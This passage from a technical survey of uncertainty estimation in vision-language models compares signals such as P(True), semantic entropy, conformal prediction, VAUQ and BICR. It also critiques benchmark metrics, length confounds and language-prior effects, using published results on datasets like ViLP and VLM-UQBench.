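Questions that need longer answers can also be of a different type, so Seifi and colleagues ran two controls. The first compares the short and long versions of MM-Vet, which have the same questions and pictures. Accuracy was almost the same (55.4% and 54.6%), but with longer answers the AUROC of maximum entropy at T = 1 dropped from 0.74 to 0.57, while P(True) rose from 0.63 to 0.73. For the second, they removed the answer options from ScienceQA and MMMU and kept the answers short. Maximum entropy, semantic entropy and kernel language entropy stayed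 within 0.03 of each other in both formats. Length therefore explains most of the change in ranking between signals. This explanation isn't specific to images, so the same pattern may well hold for text.

### Self-evaluation and the length-aware router

Of the leading signals, only P(True) clearly improves with model size. Its average AUROC across all the test sets is 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters, 0.71 for models with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.75 for models with 26 to 72 billion. Kernel language entropy stays between 0.73 and 0.75, and maximum entropy between 0.67 and 0.68. On long answers from the largest models, P(True) reaches 0.76 and kernel language entropy 0.72, even though P(True) requires less than a fifth as many runs. Kadavath and colleagues had found a similar benefit of size in text models.

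Seifi and colleagues combined these results into a router, which selects a signal after the model has answered:

1. The system counts the words in the answer.
2. If there are five or fewer, it uses maximum entropy at T = 1. Otherwise it uses P(True).
3. It converts the score into a probability of error, using questions with known answers of about the same length. This puts the two signals on a common scale.
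4. In an optional extra step, the model answers the question again with permission to write "unknown". If it does, the system treats the original answer as more uncertain than any other, whatever its score.

The basic router takes two runs and matches kernel language entropy's average AUROC of 0.74. With the extra step, it takes three runs and reaches 0.79. The researchers designed the router after seeing results on these test sets and set its scale using some of the test questions, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

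### Coverage at 20% risk

Perfect ranking does not lead to perfect coverage, because a model can only answer correctly as often as its accuracy allows. If a model gets a share a of the questions right and may have an error rate of r among its answers, a perfect signal would let it give all its right answers plus as many wrong ones as r permits. Its coverage would be

a / (1 − r)

For short answers, a is 0.62 and r is 0.20, which gives 0.78.

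| | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage with perfect ranking | 78% | 86% | 70% |
| Best single signal | 51% (kernel language entropy) | 65% (P(True)) | 36% (P(True)) |
| Router with the extra step | 49% | 68% | 36% |

The best single signals reach about half to three quarters of the possible coverage, even when one answer in five is allowed to be wrong. Seifi and colleagues attribute the gap to confident errors that no signal ranks as uncertain, and conclude that none of the methods is ready for safety-critical use.

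### What an average AUROC hides

The extra step in the router raises the average AUROC from 0.74 to 0.79 but leaves the average coverage at 48%. It moves some errors to the uncertain end of the ranking, but the threshold would have excluded most of them anyway. Coverage depends on the errors that remain among the confident answers, and AUROC doesn't distinguish these from the errors that the threshold excludes.

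The average coverage is also misleading because it mixes easy and hard questions. Among the short-answer datasets, ScienceQA has an average accuracy of 84.9%, which already meets the 20% risk limit, so many of the models can answer every question without any signal. On MMMU, where accuracy is 45.8%, none of the signals gives an average coverage above 20%. Averaging also gives each dataset the same weight, so the 60 questions of LLaVA-Bench count as much as the 2,017 of ScienceQA in the average over all datasets.

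Thresholds are also a problem. For each model and signal, Seifi and colleagues set one threshold on a mixture of all the benchmarks and applied it to each benchmark separately. The table gives the share of decisions to answer or abstain that were correct.

| Rule | ScienceQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 84.9% | 45.8% |
| Always abstain | 15.1% | 54.2% |
| P(True) | 64.3% | 66.6% |
| Maximum entropy at T = 1 | 85.7% | 56.1% |
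| Kernel language entropy | 85.2% | 58.5% |

P(True) has a respectable AUROC of 0.77 on ScienceQA, but its threshold does much worse than always answering. Only 15.1% of the answers were wrong, so the system must have withheld right answers to at least a fifth of all questions. On MMMU, P(True) has the best threshold. The other two signals' thresholds are barely better than always answering on ScienceQA and only modestly better than always abstaining on MMMU. A signal can therefore pass the ranking test on both datasets and still fail the threshold test, although this comparison covers only questions with images.

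### Comparisons with text

Seifi and colleagues did not test the same signals on matching text questions. The closest text comparison is the *Nature* study by Farquhar and colleagues, which also used sentence-length answers. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 in that study and 0.64 on FSVQA200, while P(True) had 0.70 and 0.72. If models repeat their visual errors, one would expect semantic entropy's AUROC to fall more than P(True)'s. But the two studies used different models, questions and entailment judges, and the opinion questions in FSVQA200 may account for some of the difference.

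*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. It studies stated confidence using IsoBench, a test that presents the same content as an image or as text. For example, a mathematical function can appear as a graph or an equation, and a network as a drawing or a table of connections. The researchers grouped answers by stated confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This average is the calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

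| Model | Calibration error on images | Calibration error on text |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| InternVL3-78B | 0.412 | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.431 | 0.200 |

Calibration was worse on images than on text for every model in the table except OpenAI's o3. Xuan and colleagues attribute the better results of o3 and o4-mini to training that makes images part of the models' reasoning. That explanation is uncertain, since both are closed models from one company and o4-mini was still less well calibrated on images.

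The gap in calibration error between images and text may also reflect accuracy more than confidence. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 53.7% of the image questions right. If it was overconfident throughout, its calibration error of 0.431 means that its average stated confidence was about 97%. A model that gave 97% confidence for every answer would have the two errors in the table if it got 54% right from images and 77% from text, though its confidence would be equally uninformative in both cases. Seifi and colleagues found similar behavior in their own models, which gave the maximum confidence for 80.7% of the answers from which a confidence value could be read.

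A confidence score can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to abstain. Wieczorek and colleagues give the example of a model that always states a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, so every answer gets the same score. The IsoBench results therefore show that stated confidence is often less well calibrated when the input is an image, but not whether it is also worse at ranking answers.

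Xuan and colleagues tried to improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence by separating perception from reasoning. The model first describes the image and rates its confidence in the description, then answers the question with that rating in its context. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, this lowered the calibration error from 0.431 to 0.365. Accuracy also rose by 3.3 percentage points, which could account for half of the drop in calibration error.

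### Conformal prediction

None of the signals so far comes with a guarantee about the error rate. Conformal prediction adds one by replacing the single answer with a set of possible answers. Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, applied it to 18 vision-language models on six multiple-choice datasets. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The researcher takes n calibration questions with known answers and gives each a score of one minus the model's probability for the right option.
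2. For a target of 90%, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, when the scores are in increasing order.
3. For a new question, the set contains every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every option the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

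The set is guaranteed to contain the right option at least 90% of the time if the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions. The new question's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the calibration scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but a poor model needs larger sets. The sets averaged about two options on ScienceQA and about eight on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with up to ten options.

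Azad and colleagues found that larger models had smaller sets, and concluded that models with more knowledge are also better at detecting gaps in it. But the larger models were also more accurate, and a model that more often gives the right option a high probability will have smaller sets even if its signal is no better at identifying errors.

A system could answer only when the set contains a single option and abstain otherwise. The 90% guarantee does not apply to those answers alone, because it is an average over all questions. Suppose 80% of a user's photographs are clear and 20% are blurred. The sets could contain the right option for 98% of the clear photographs and only 58% of the blurred ones, and the overall rate would still be 90%. Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026) note in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* that a full guarantee for each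 kind of case is unattainable. They tried adapting the sets to how closely a new image resembles the calibration images. Plain similarity between visual features did not help, but a transformed version made the sets smaller on average while preserving the overall guarantee.

Even the overall guarantee depends on the new questions resembling the calibration questions. Azad and colleagues met this condition by calibrating on half of each dataset and testing on the other half. Coverage was close to the target, falling slightly short on some of the harder datasets. A threshold set on text questions or sharp photographs has no such guarantee when users send blurred photographs.

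## Estimators designed to check whether the image was used

Vision-language models sometimes answer a question about an image from the question's wording alone. Token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy can miss this because they measure a model's confidence without testing whether that confidence depends on the image. Researchers have therefore built estimators that change or remove the image and measure how the model responds.

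Two of these estimators measure how much the model's answers vary when the input changes slightly. *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) blurs the image and rewords the question. Visual Semantic Entropy (Huy and colleagues) adds noise to the image and leaves the question unchanged. The other two check whether the model stays confident when part or all of the image is hidden. *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) hides the patches that the model attends to most. *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) uses blacked-out images to train a hidden-state probe called BICR.

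| Estimator | Access needed | Runs per question | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Uncertainty | Text | 6 | A model that rewords questions and compares meanings |
| Visual Semantic Entropy | Text | 11 | A model that compares meanings |
| VAUQ | Token probabilities and attention weights | 1, plus extra passes that generate no text | Two settings chosen on held-out questions |
| BICR | Hidden states | 1 | Training on questions with known answers |

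Adding noise to the image and hiding the relevant object suit different errors. If a model mistakes a bag for a pouch, noise may change its answer to "bag". Hiding the bag would probably lower the model's confidence whether or not it had identified the bag correctly, so the drop wouldn't reveal the mistake. If a model calls a horse brown without using the picture, hiding the horse should leave its confidence unchanged, which indicates that the image wasn't used. Noise would leave the answer unchanged too, but a method that measures variation would count this stability as evidence that the answer is right.

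### Blurring the image and rewording the question

Zhang and colleagues saw two faults in earlier detectors. Some ask a stronger model to grade the answer, which fails if the grader lacks the same knowledge. Semantic entropy needs no grader, but it fails when every sample repeats the same error. VL-Uncertainty tries to break up that agreement:

1. The model answers the original question at a temperature of 0.1.
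2. The system makes five copies of the image with increasing blur, at radii from 0.6 to 1.4. A small language model rewords the question five times, at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.5.
3. The system pairs the mildest blur with the mildest rewording, and so on. The model answers each pair at a higher temperature than in step 1.
4. A language model groups the five new answers by meaning. If the entropy of the groups is above 1, the system labels the original answer wrong.

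Five answers can split into only seven combinations of group sizes, so the score has seven possible values. With natural logarithms, a split of three, one and one scores 0.95, while two, two and one scores 1.05. The threshold of 1 therefore accepts the original answer whenever at least three of the five new answers agree with each other, even if the original answer differs from them.

In tests of ten open models on MM-Vet, LLaVA-Bench, MMMU and ScienceQA, VL-Uncertainty correctly labeled a larger share of answers as right or wrong than semantic entropy did. The gap ranged from 0.2 to 20 percentage points across all 40 combinations. This share is the same metric as abstain accuracy, so unlike AUROC it depends on the model's error rate and on the threshold, which was 1 in every experiment. Semantic entropy samples answers to an unchanged input, which vary less than answers to altered inputs,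 so it exceeds 1 less often. A lower threshold for semantic entropy might have closed part of the gap.

Later AUROC comparisons support this doubt. On A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that also require general knowledge, Huy and colleagues found that VL-Uncertainty beat semantic entropy on two of five models and lost on the other three. Park and colleagues found that with LLaVA-1.5-7B, VL-Uncertainty scored slightly higher than semantic entropy on MM-Vet (0.823 versus 0.813) but much lower on questions that require locating evidence in an image (0.652 versus 0.751).

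The original results also depend heavily on the settings. On MM-Vet with LLaVA-1.5-7B, detection accuracy was 72.5% for semantic entropy, 74.3% with rewording alone, 77.1% with blur alone and 82.1% with both. But the three other ranges of blur that Zhang and colleagues tried scored between 74.3% and 76.2%. Using a larger version of the rewording model reduced the score to 73.4%, and replacing the blur with noise reduced it to 73.9%, which is lower than rewording alone. MM-Vet is small, and the reported settings are the ones that scored best on the test questions, so 82.1% is probably an overestimate.

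Blurring is also assumed to preserve the meaning of the image. That is reasonable when the question is whether a picture shows a horse, but even mild blur can make an expiration date in small print unreadable. A model that read the date correctly in the original image might then give several different dates for the blurred versions, and the system would reject a correct answer.

### Whether confident visual tokens hide errors

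Huy and colleagues tested whether a confident misreading of an image keeps semantic entropy low. They used ViLP, a set of 300 questions that each come with three images. One image matches the answer the wording suggests, and the other two contradict it. For a question about a horse's color, for example, the first image might show a brown horse and the others a green one and a blue one.

The experiment had four steps:

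1. The researchers took the contradictory images and kept only the questions that the model answered wrongly.
2. They took the model's final-layer hidden state at the position of each visual token and passed it through the layer that normally predicts the next word. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary.
3. They computed the entropy of these probabilities and averaged it over the image. A low average means that the model represents the image with confidence.
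4. They compared the semantic entropy of the 20% of cases with the lowest average and the 20% with the highest.

Since all the answers were wrong, a good signal would be high in both groups. With Qwen2.5-VL, semantic entropy was high only in the group with uncertain visual tokens. When the researchers added noise to the images and sampled again, semantic entropy also rose in the confident group.

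The average increase in entropy was 0.16 for Qwen2.5-VL on ViLP and between 0.08 and 0.09 for three other combinations of model and dataset, though one of those three increases was not statistically significant. These increases are small, since entropy can reach 2.30 with ten samples. The test also leaves out right answers, and if noise raised their entropy just as much, the signal would be no better at separating them from wrong ones.

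The result is consistent with the encoder argument, but it doesn't show that the encoder causes the errors. The hidden states come from the last layer of the language model, after it has combined the image with other information. Models also learn to predict words at text positions, so the word probabilities at image positions are only a rough measure of confidence.

### Which change makes the answers vary

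If VL-Uncertainty's answers vary, the cause could be the blur or the rewording. Huy and colleagues separated the two by combining every rewording of a question with every noisy copy of its image. They grouped the answers by meaning and computed two purities for each group c:

P_T(c) = (answers in c from its most common wording) / (answers in c)

P_I(c) = (answers in c from its most common image) / (answers in c)

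Suppose there are three wordings and three noisy images. The first wording yields "pouch" with every image, and the other two always yield "bag". The "pouch" group has three answers, with a text purity of 1 and an image purity of 1/3. The "bag" group has six answers, with a text purity of 1/2 and an image purity of 1/3. Weighted by group size, text purity is 0.67 and image purity is 0.33. The higher text purity shows that the wording determined the answer.

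On ViLP, text purity was higher than image purity for all four models. The difference was largest for Qwen2.5-VL (54.3% versus 38.8%) and smallest for Gemma 3 (37.4% versus 34.6%). Huy and colleagues conclude that joint changes mainly measure sensitivity to the prompt.

However, how much the wording dominates depends on the strength of each change. Measured in a separate embedding model, the rewordings moved the input more than four times as far as the noise did, so stronger noise might have raised image purity. VL-Uncertainty's own results are compatible with the wording dominating. Blur alone improved detection more than rewording alone, which suggests that rewording causes more variation but that this variation is less informative about errors. Answers that change with the wording can still reveal an error, but they don't show whether the model used the image.

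### Adding noise to the image alone

Visual Semantic Entropy keeps the question fixed and varies the image. The model first answers the original question. The system then makes ten copies of the image with slight random noise, samples one answer for each copy at temperature 1, and groups the answers by meaning.

In place of entropy, the method uses a score that takes account of how different the groups are. This addresses another fault that Huy and colleagues identified. Methods that average the distance between every pair of answers also count differences in wording within a group. The new score represents each group k by its most typical answer p_k and ignores differences within the group:

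u = Σ_{k≠k'} w_k w_k' d(p_k, p_k')

w_k is the group's share of the answers and d is the distance in meaning between two typical answers. Suppose six of ten answers are "pouch", three are "bag" and one is "pocket", with distances of 0.6 between pouch and bag, 0.5 between pouch and pocket, and 0.8 between bag and pocket. Each pair counts twice, so the score is 2 × (0.108 + 0.030 + 0.024), or 0.32. If all three distances were 1, the score would be 0.54, but semantic entropy would be 0.90 in both cases.

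On ViLP with Qwen2.5-VL, the method had an AUROC of 0.650, compared with 0.535 for semantic entropy. With Gemma 3, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.665 and 0.660. The method had the highest AUROC in every comparison that Huy and colleagues report, but some margins are small, such as 0.767 to 0.758 on OK-VQA, another set of questions that require general knowledge.

Most of the improvement comes from the noise, as these AUROCs on A-OKVQA show:

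| Model | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy with noisy images | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.702 | 0.761 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.798 |

A developer who already uses semantic entropy could get most of the benefit by sampling from noisy copies of the image, with no extra runs of the model. By contrast, Seifi and colleagues saw no change in AUROC when they blurred images to different degrees. Huy and colleagues recommend a single, small perturbation strength, because larger changes make the input too different from the original image. In their tests, mild blur worked better than noise for Gemma 3 but worse for Qwen2.5-VL.

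Two further experiments raise doubts about what the noise reveals. In the first, the researchers located the objects named in each question and answer. The score's AUROC was 0.711 without noise, 0.791 with noise only on those objects, and 0.752 with noise everywhere else. About half of the gain therefore doesn't require changing the relevant part of the picture.

In the second, they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 20 to as much as 500, and the AUROC fell only slightly. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, noise that strong would destroy most pictures. A signal that still works at that noise level must partly measure something other than ambiguity in the picture, perhaps how hard the question is.

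### Hiding the part of the image that the model attends to

In an initial pilot on ViLP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, Park and colleagues paired the same prompts with images that match the wording and images that contradict it. They compared four signals: token entropy, stated confidence, semantic entropy and EigenScore, which measures how much the hidden states differ between sampled answers. All four did substantially worse on the contradictory images. Token entropy's AUROC fell by 40.9%, from about 0.83 to slightly below chance, and EigenScore's fell by 26.0%.

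A language prior can make an uncertainty signal perform worse than chance. A model that is sure horses are brown will answer correctly when the image shows a brown horse, but it will give the same confident answer when the horse is green, so low entropy becomes a sign of error on images that contradict the prior.

VAUQ adds a measure of how much the image contributed to the model's confidence:

1. The model answers the question, and the system computes the average token entropy of the answer, H(y | v, t), where v is the visual tokens, t the question and y the answer.
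2. The system adds up the attention that the answer's tokens pay to each image patch in the middle and later layers.
3. It blocks attention to the patches with the highest totals, for example the top 60%, and computes the entropy of the same answer again.
4. It combines the two values, with a weight α on the increase:

IS = H(y | v_masked, t) − H(y | v, t)

s = H(y | v, t) − α · IS

A high score s means that the answer is doubtful. Take two answers that both have an entropy of 0.4, and set α to 0.6, the value used for LLaVA-1.5-7B on ViLP:

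| | Entropy with the full image | Entropy after masking | Increase | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Plain entropy doesn't distinguish these answers. VAUQ rates B as more uncertain because hiding most of the image regions the model attended to hardly changed its confidence.

VAUQ had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, although its lead was only 0.001 in two of them. On ViLP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reached 0.770, compared with 0.637 for semantic entropy. VL-Uncertainty scored higher than VAUQ on MM-Vet with the same model (0.823 against 0.815) and on ViLP with InternVL3.5-8B (0.674 against 0.652). VAUQ was also much faster, taking 0.73 seconds per question with LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy and 13.6 for VL-Uncertainty.

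Separate results for the two kinds of ViLP image show what each part of the score contributes. The table gives AUROC.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, image matches | LLaVA-1.5-7B, image contradicts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image matches | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 0.832 | 0.484 | 0.684 | 0.445 |
| Increase after masking alone | 0.609 | 0.752 | 0.565 | 0.630 |
| VAUQ | 0.836 | 0.704 | 0.681 | 0.601 |

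On contradictory images, the increase after masking works better alone than in the full score, because the entropy term is misleading. On matching images, combining it with entropy works barely better than entropy alone. VAUQ is a compromise for a user who doesn't know which kind of image to expect.

Park and colleagues chose α separately for each model and dataset using held-out questions, and the best values ranged from 0.1 to 2.0. At 0.1, which they used for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 on two of the four datasets, answers A and B would score 0.32 and 0.395. The score is then mostly entropy, so good results on those datasets are little evidence that it checks whether the image was used. Settings chosen on one dataset can still work on another. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, settings chosen on MM-Vet gave an AUROC of 0.723 on CVBench, a test of spatial perception and counting, compared with 0.732 for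 settings chosen on CVBench itself.

The attention step works reasonably well. On a dataset that marks where the evidence for each answer is, the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B was 0.786 with the marked region masked, 0.778 with the most attended patches masked, and 0.752 with the whole image removed. In one failure case with several prominent objects, the model's attention missed some of the relevant ones. In another example, the model attended to the right region and still answered wrongly. A model that misreads what it looks at may lose as much confidence after masking as one that reads it correctly, so VAUQ is better suited to detecting when a model ignores an image than when it misreads one.

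### Training a probe with a black image

Khanmohammadi and colleagues found a similar fault in hidden-state probes. An ordinary probe receives only the states that the model produces with the image present, so it has no examples of states to which the image contributes nothing. BICR provides such examples during training.

For each training question, the researchers run the model once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. They save the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes an answer. A small neural network, the probe, converts each state into a confidence between 0 and 1. The vision-language model itself doesn't change. Training minimizes the sum of three terms. One rewards correct predictions of whether the answer is right, one improves calibration, and the third is a ranking loss:

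L_rank = Σ_i y_i · max(0, γ − (p_i^real − p_i^black)) / Σ_i y_i

Here y_i is 1 if the model's answer to question i is right and 0 otherwise, p_i^real and p_i^black are the probe's confidence with the real and black images, and γ is the smallest acceptable gap between them. Suppose γ is 0.15 and the probe gives a right answer a confidence of 0.80 with the real image. If it gives 0.75 with the black image, the gap is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.10. If it gives 0.60, the gap is 0.20 and there is no penalty. The term excludes wrong answers because the researchers saw no reason why a wrong answer should depend on the image in one direction or the other.

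After training, the probe needs only the state for the real image. Like P(I know), it can flag a question before the model starts generating an answer.

The researchers trained the probe on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs from the GQA dataset. They tested it on 30,514 questions from seven sources, including medical images, financial charts and college exams. The table gives averages over five open models.

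| Signal | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.557 | 0.380 |
| Stated confidence, from a second prompt | 0.656 | 0.275 |
| InternalInspector, a larger probe that reads every layer | 0.749 | 0.083 |
| P(I know) | 0.766 | 0.093 |
| BICR | 0.786 | 0.071 |

BICR had the highest AUROC on each of the five models, but the margin on Gemma 3 27B was only 0.005. InternalInspector had a lower calibration error than BICR on Qwen3-VL-8B (0.054 versus 0.089) and Gemma 3 (0.043 versus 0.070).

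These AUROCs pool questions from seven sources that differ greatly in difficulty. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 88.7% of the questions about whether an object is present, but only 37.2% of the exam questions with ten options. Any of the methods could therefore raise its AUROC by recognizing the type of question, as some text probes may do, so an average of 0.786 is less impressive than it looks.

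The ranking loss seems to help, since BICR's average AUROC fell to 0.753 without it. The size of the effect is less certain, because P(I know), which has the same design but no ranking loss, reached 0.766. The black images and the calibration term together therefore raise AUROC by 0.020 or 0.034, depending on which version without them is used as the baseline.

It is also unclear whether the probe learns to recognize the absence of an image. On Qwen3-VL-8B, Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced the black images with white ones, random noise, heavily blurred versions of the originals, or the original pixels in random order. AUROC dropped from 0.801 to between 0.678 and 0.722. All four substitutes did worse than P(I know), which reached 0.772 on this model without a second image. If training simply taught the probe that confidence should depend on visible evidence, white images should have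 worked nearly as well as black ones.

### Video, audio and other inputs

*Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended VL-Uncertainty's method to other inputs. It drops frames from a video or cuts the clip, and it changes the volume or pitch of audio. It also handles point clouds, which represent objects as points in three dimensions. On one audio dataset, its AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.621 for semantic entropy. On video, its AUROC ranged from 0.524 to 0.674, so on some video questions it was barely better than guessing.

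*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) presents a way to check whether a model used the images, audio or video it was given, without access to the model's internals. The method samples six answers with written reasoning, and a separate embedding model turns the reasoning steps and the media into vectors. One score measures how closely each reasoning step matches some part of the media. The method uses such scores to weight the votes for each answer. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the combined score averaged an AUROC of 0.605, compared with 0.593 for plain self-consistency. On audio questions, self-consistency scored 0.451, so agreement among Gemini's samples tended to be slightly higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

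As a control, the researchers paired each question with the media from another question and recomputed how well the whole answer matched the media. This match score separated right from wrong answers better with the true media in all eight combinations of model and question type, so it does contain information from the input. But the average difference was only 0.027 in AUROC. In the final confidence value it shrank to between 0.003 and 0.007, no more than random pairings would produce, so a score can depend on the media even when the confidence built from it hardly does.

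### Right answers that come from language priors

All of these estimators have a problem when a model answers correctly without using the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how common this is by replacing each test image with a random photograph and checking whether the first token of the answer changed. Depending on the model, the token stayed the same for 30% (Gemma 3) to 63% (DeepSeek-VL2) of questions. The unchanged answers were right more often than the others. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 73.5% of them were right, compared with 65.9% of those that changed.

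Withholding every answer that didn't depend on the image would thus make Qwen3-VL-8B less reliable. These answers make up 37.4% of the total, so coverage would fall to 62.6%, and the error rate would rise from 31.3% for all answers to 34.1% for the remaining ones.

However, the test overstates how often models ignore the image. If the question is whether there is a spoon in the picture, a random replacement probably has no spoon either, so a model that uses both pictures correctly will answer "no" twice. Questions of this kind make up 29.5% of the test set, and the right answer to half of them is "no". Models that write full sentences may also begin their answers with the same word whatever the picture shows.

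BICR handles these cases fairly well because it predicts whether an answer is right and uses the black image only to guide training. Its average confidence on Qwen3-VL-8B's unchanged answers was 0.69, close to the share that were right. When an unchanged answer was wrong but the model had given its first token a probability above 0.8, BICR's confidence averaged 0.49, compared with 0.67 for P(I know). On the same kind of error from LLaVA-NeXT-13B, BICR's confidence still averaged 0.71.

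VAUQ is more exposed to the problem. If answer B in the example above were right, its score of 0.37 would still mark it as more doubtful than A. This is why the increase after masking is a weak signal on matching images, and why the best weight depends on how often pictures contradict expectations. Visual Semantic Entropy tends to give low uncertainty scores to answers that come from language priors, right or wrong, because noise doesn't change them. It can also give a high score to a lucky guess about an ambiguous picture, as Huy and colleagues show in one of their failure cases. AUROC counts that high score as a mistake, although abstaining would have been reasonable.

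Whether such answers should count as knowledge depends on the use. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, a right answer is never a knowledge gap, so a system should give it. But someone who photographs a carton to check that it contains milk learns nothing from a model that would say "milk" about any carton. The model may be right nine times out of ten and still miss the one carton that contains something else, which is the mistake the person wanted to avoid. Tests with ordinary photographs hardly penalize this failure, so developers of tools for such checks need test images that contradict expectations, like those in ViLP.

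## Experiments that change the evidence and watch the signal

Most results on image questions are averages over a benchmark, where the right and wrong answers belong to different questions. A signal can do well on such an average by tracking how hard the questions are, even if it doesn't depend on the picture at all. Researchers can rule this out with matched pairs, in which they keep the question, change the picture, and compare the signal before and after. If uncertainty rises when a model reads an expiration date from a blurred copy of a photograph instead of the sharp original, the difficulty of the question can't explain the rise.

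VLM-UQBench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, includes both designs. One part compares groups of different photographs, and the other edits the same photograph or question.

### Photographs grouped by what is wrong with them

The groups come from VizWiz, a collection of questions from blind people. Five crowd workers had already marked why people might answer each question differently. Wang and colleagues used these marks to form the groups, and three experts then removed unclear cases. The AUROC in the table measures how well a signal separates each group from 150 clean items, not how well it separates wrong answers from right ones.

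| Group | Rule | Items | AUROC of semantic entropy, nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | At least four of five workers blamed a poor picture | 150 | 0.67–0.87 |
| Text | At least three called the question invalid or subjective | 150 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Cross-modal | All five called the question ambiguous, or all five found no answer in the picture | 122 | 0.66–0.81 |

Semantic entropy detects many of the poor pictures. The cross-modal group is the hardest on eight of the nine models, though by at most 0.015 on two of those eight. This group is a weak test of missing evidence because 113 of its 122 items are ambiguous questions and only nine have a picture that lacks the answer. The benchmark's labeled photographs include almost no typical visual gaps, such as a date printed on the other side of a package.

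Another problem is that the clean group may include unanswerable items. In a separate sample that Wang and colleagues chose by the same rule, 21.4% of the crowd's answers were "unanswerable". If the clean group is similar, some of its items should get a high uncertainty score, which would lower every AUROC in the table.

P(True) did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.29 for detecting poor pictures on Gemma 4 12B. The model tended to rate its answers as more likely to be true when the picture was poor. This may be because many of those answers were true statements such as "the image is too blurry". When "Answer with a short phrase" was added to the prompt, the model declined less often and the AUROC rose to 0.79.

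### Answer length as a rival explanation

On Gemma 4 12B, the number of words in the answer separates poor pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model declined to answer 71% of the questions about poor pictures and 3% of those about clean ones, and explaining that a label is too blurry to read takes more words than giving an answer such as "cream cheese". The table shows the same comparison for six of the nine models. Wang and colleagues controlled for length in two ways, by comparing only answers of equal length and by subtracting the trend that links length and uncertainty in clean items. The last column gives the lower of the two results.

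| Model | Declined, poor / clean pictures | Semantic entropy | Length alone | Best sampling-based signal after length control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 71% / 3% | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63% / 3% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% / 1% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% / 2% | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 19% / 2% | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
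| InternVL3.5-8B | 8% / 1% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

When a model often declines, a good AUROC on this test is weak evidence that the signal adds anything to what a user can read in the reply. The signals clearly do add something for models that usually answer anyway. An external signal also matters most for these models, because their replies give little warning.

This is not a good reason to dismiss the signals for the first kind of model. Declining is itself a response to the poor picture, so holding length constant removes some real information along with the confound. Declining can also make semantic entropy look worse than it is. If ten samples all say the photograph is too blurry, they share one meaning, so their semantic entropy is 0.

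The correction also depends on how length is measured and on the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.51 becomes 0.66 when length is measured on the full answer instead of its first 20 tokens, where the benchmark cuts every answer. When Gemma is told to answer in a short phrase, its best signal reaches 0.88 on poor pictures, and length alone reaches 0.82. A length baseline is an easy check, but its result holds only for the model and prompt tested.

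Captions have a similar confound. Models invent more objects toward the end of a caption, so a word's position is already a good predictor of whether the object it names is invented. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that use a model's attention or internal vectors to flag objects that aren't in the picture. Averaged over six models, the best of these methods had an AUROC of 0.813, and position relative to caption length had 0.805.

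Chen and colleagues tested whether the methods use an object's position in the text by deleting the sentences before it and recomputing its score. As a control, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which removed the content but kept the object in about the same place. For two attention-based methods, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the drop in the score. Methods like these fall to near chance in a setting where the invented objects come early.

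### The same picture before and after an edit

The second part of VLM-UQBench uses 900 clean items from VizWiz, VQA v2 and CLEVR. CLEVR contains computer-generated scenes of simple solids, with a record of every object. Wang and colleagues applied seven kinds of edit to the picture (such as blur, noise and darkening), five to the question (such as typos and vague rewording), and three to the relation between the picture and the question.

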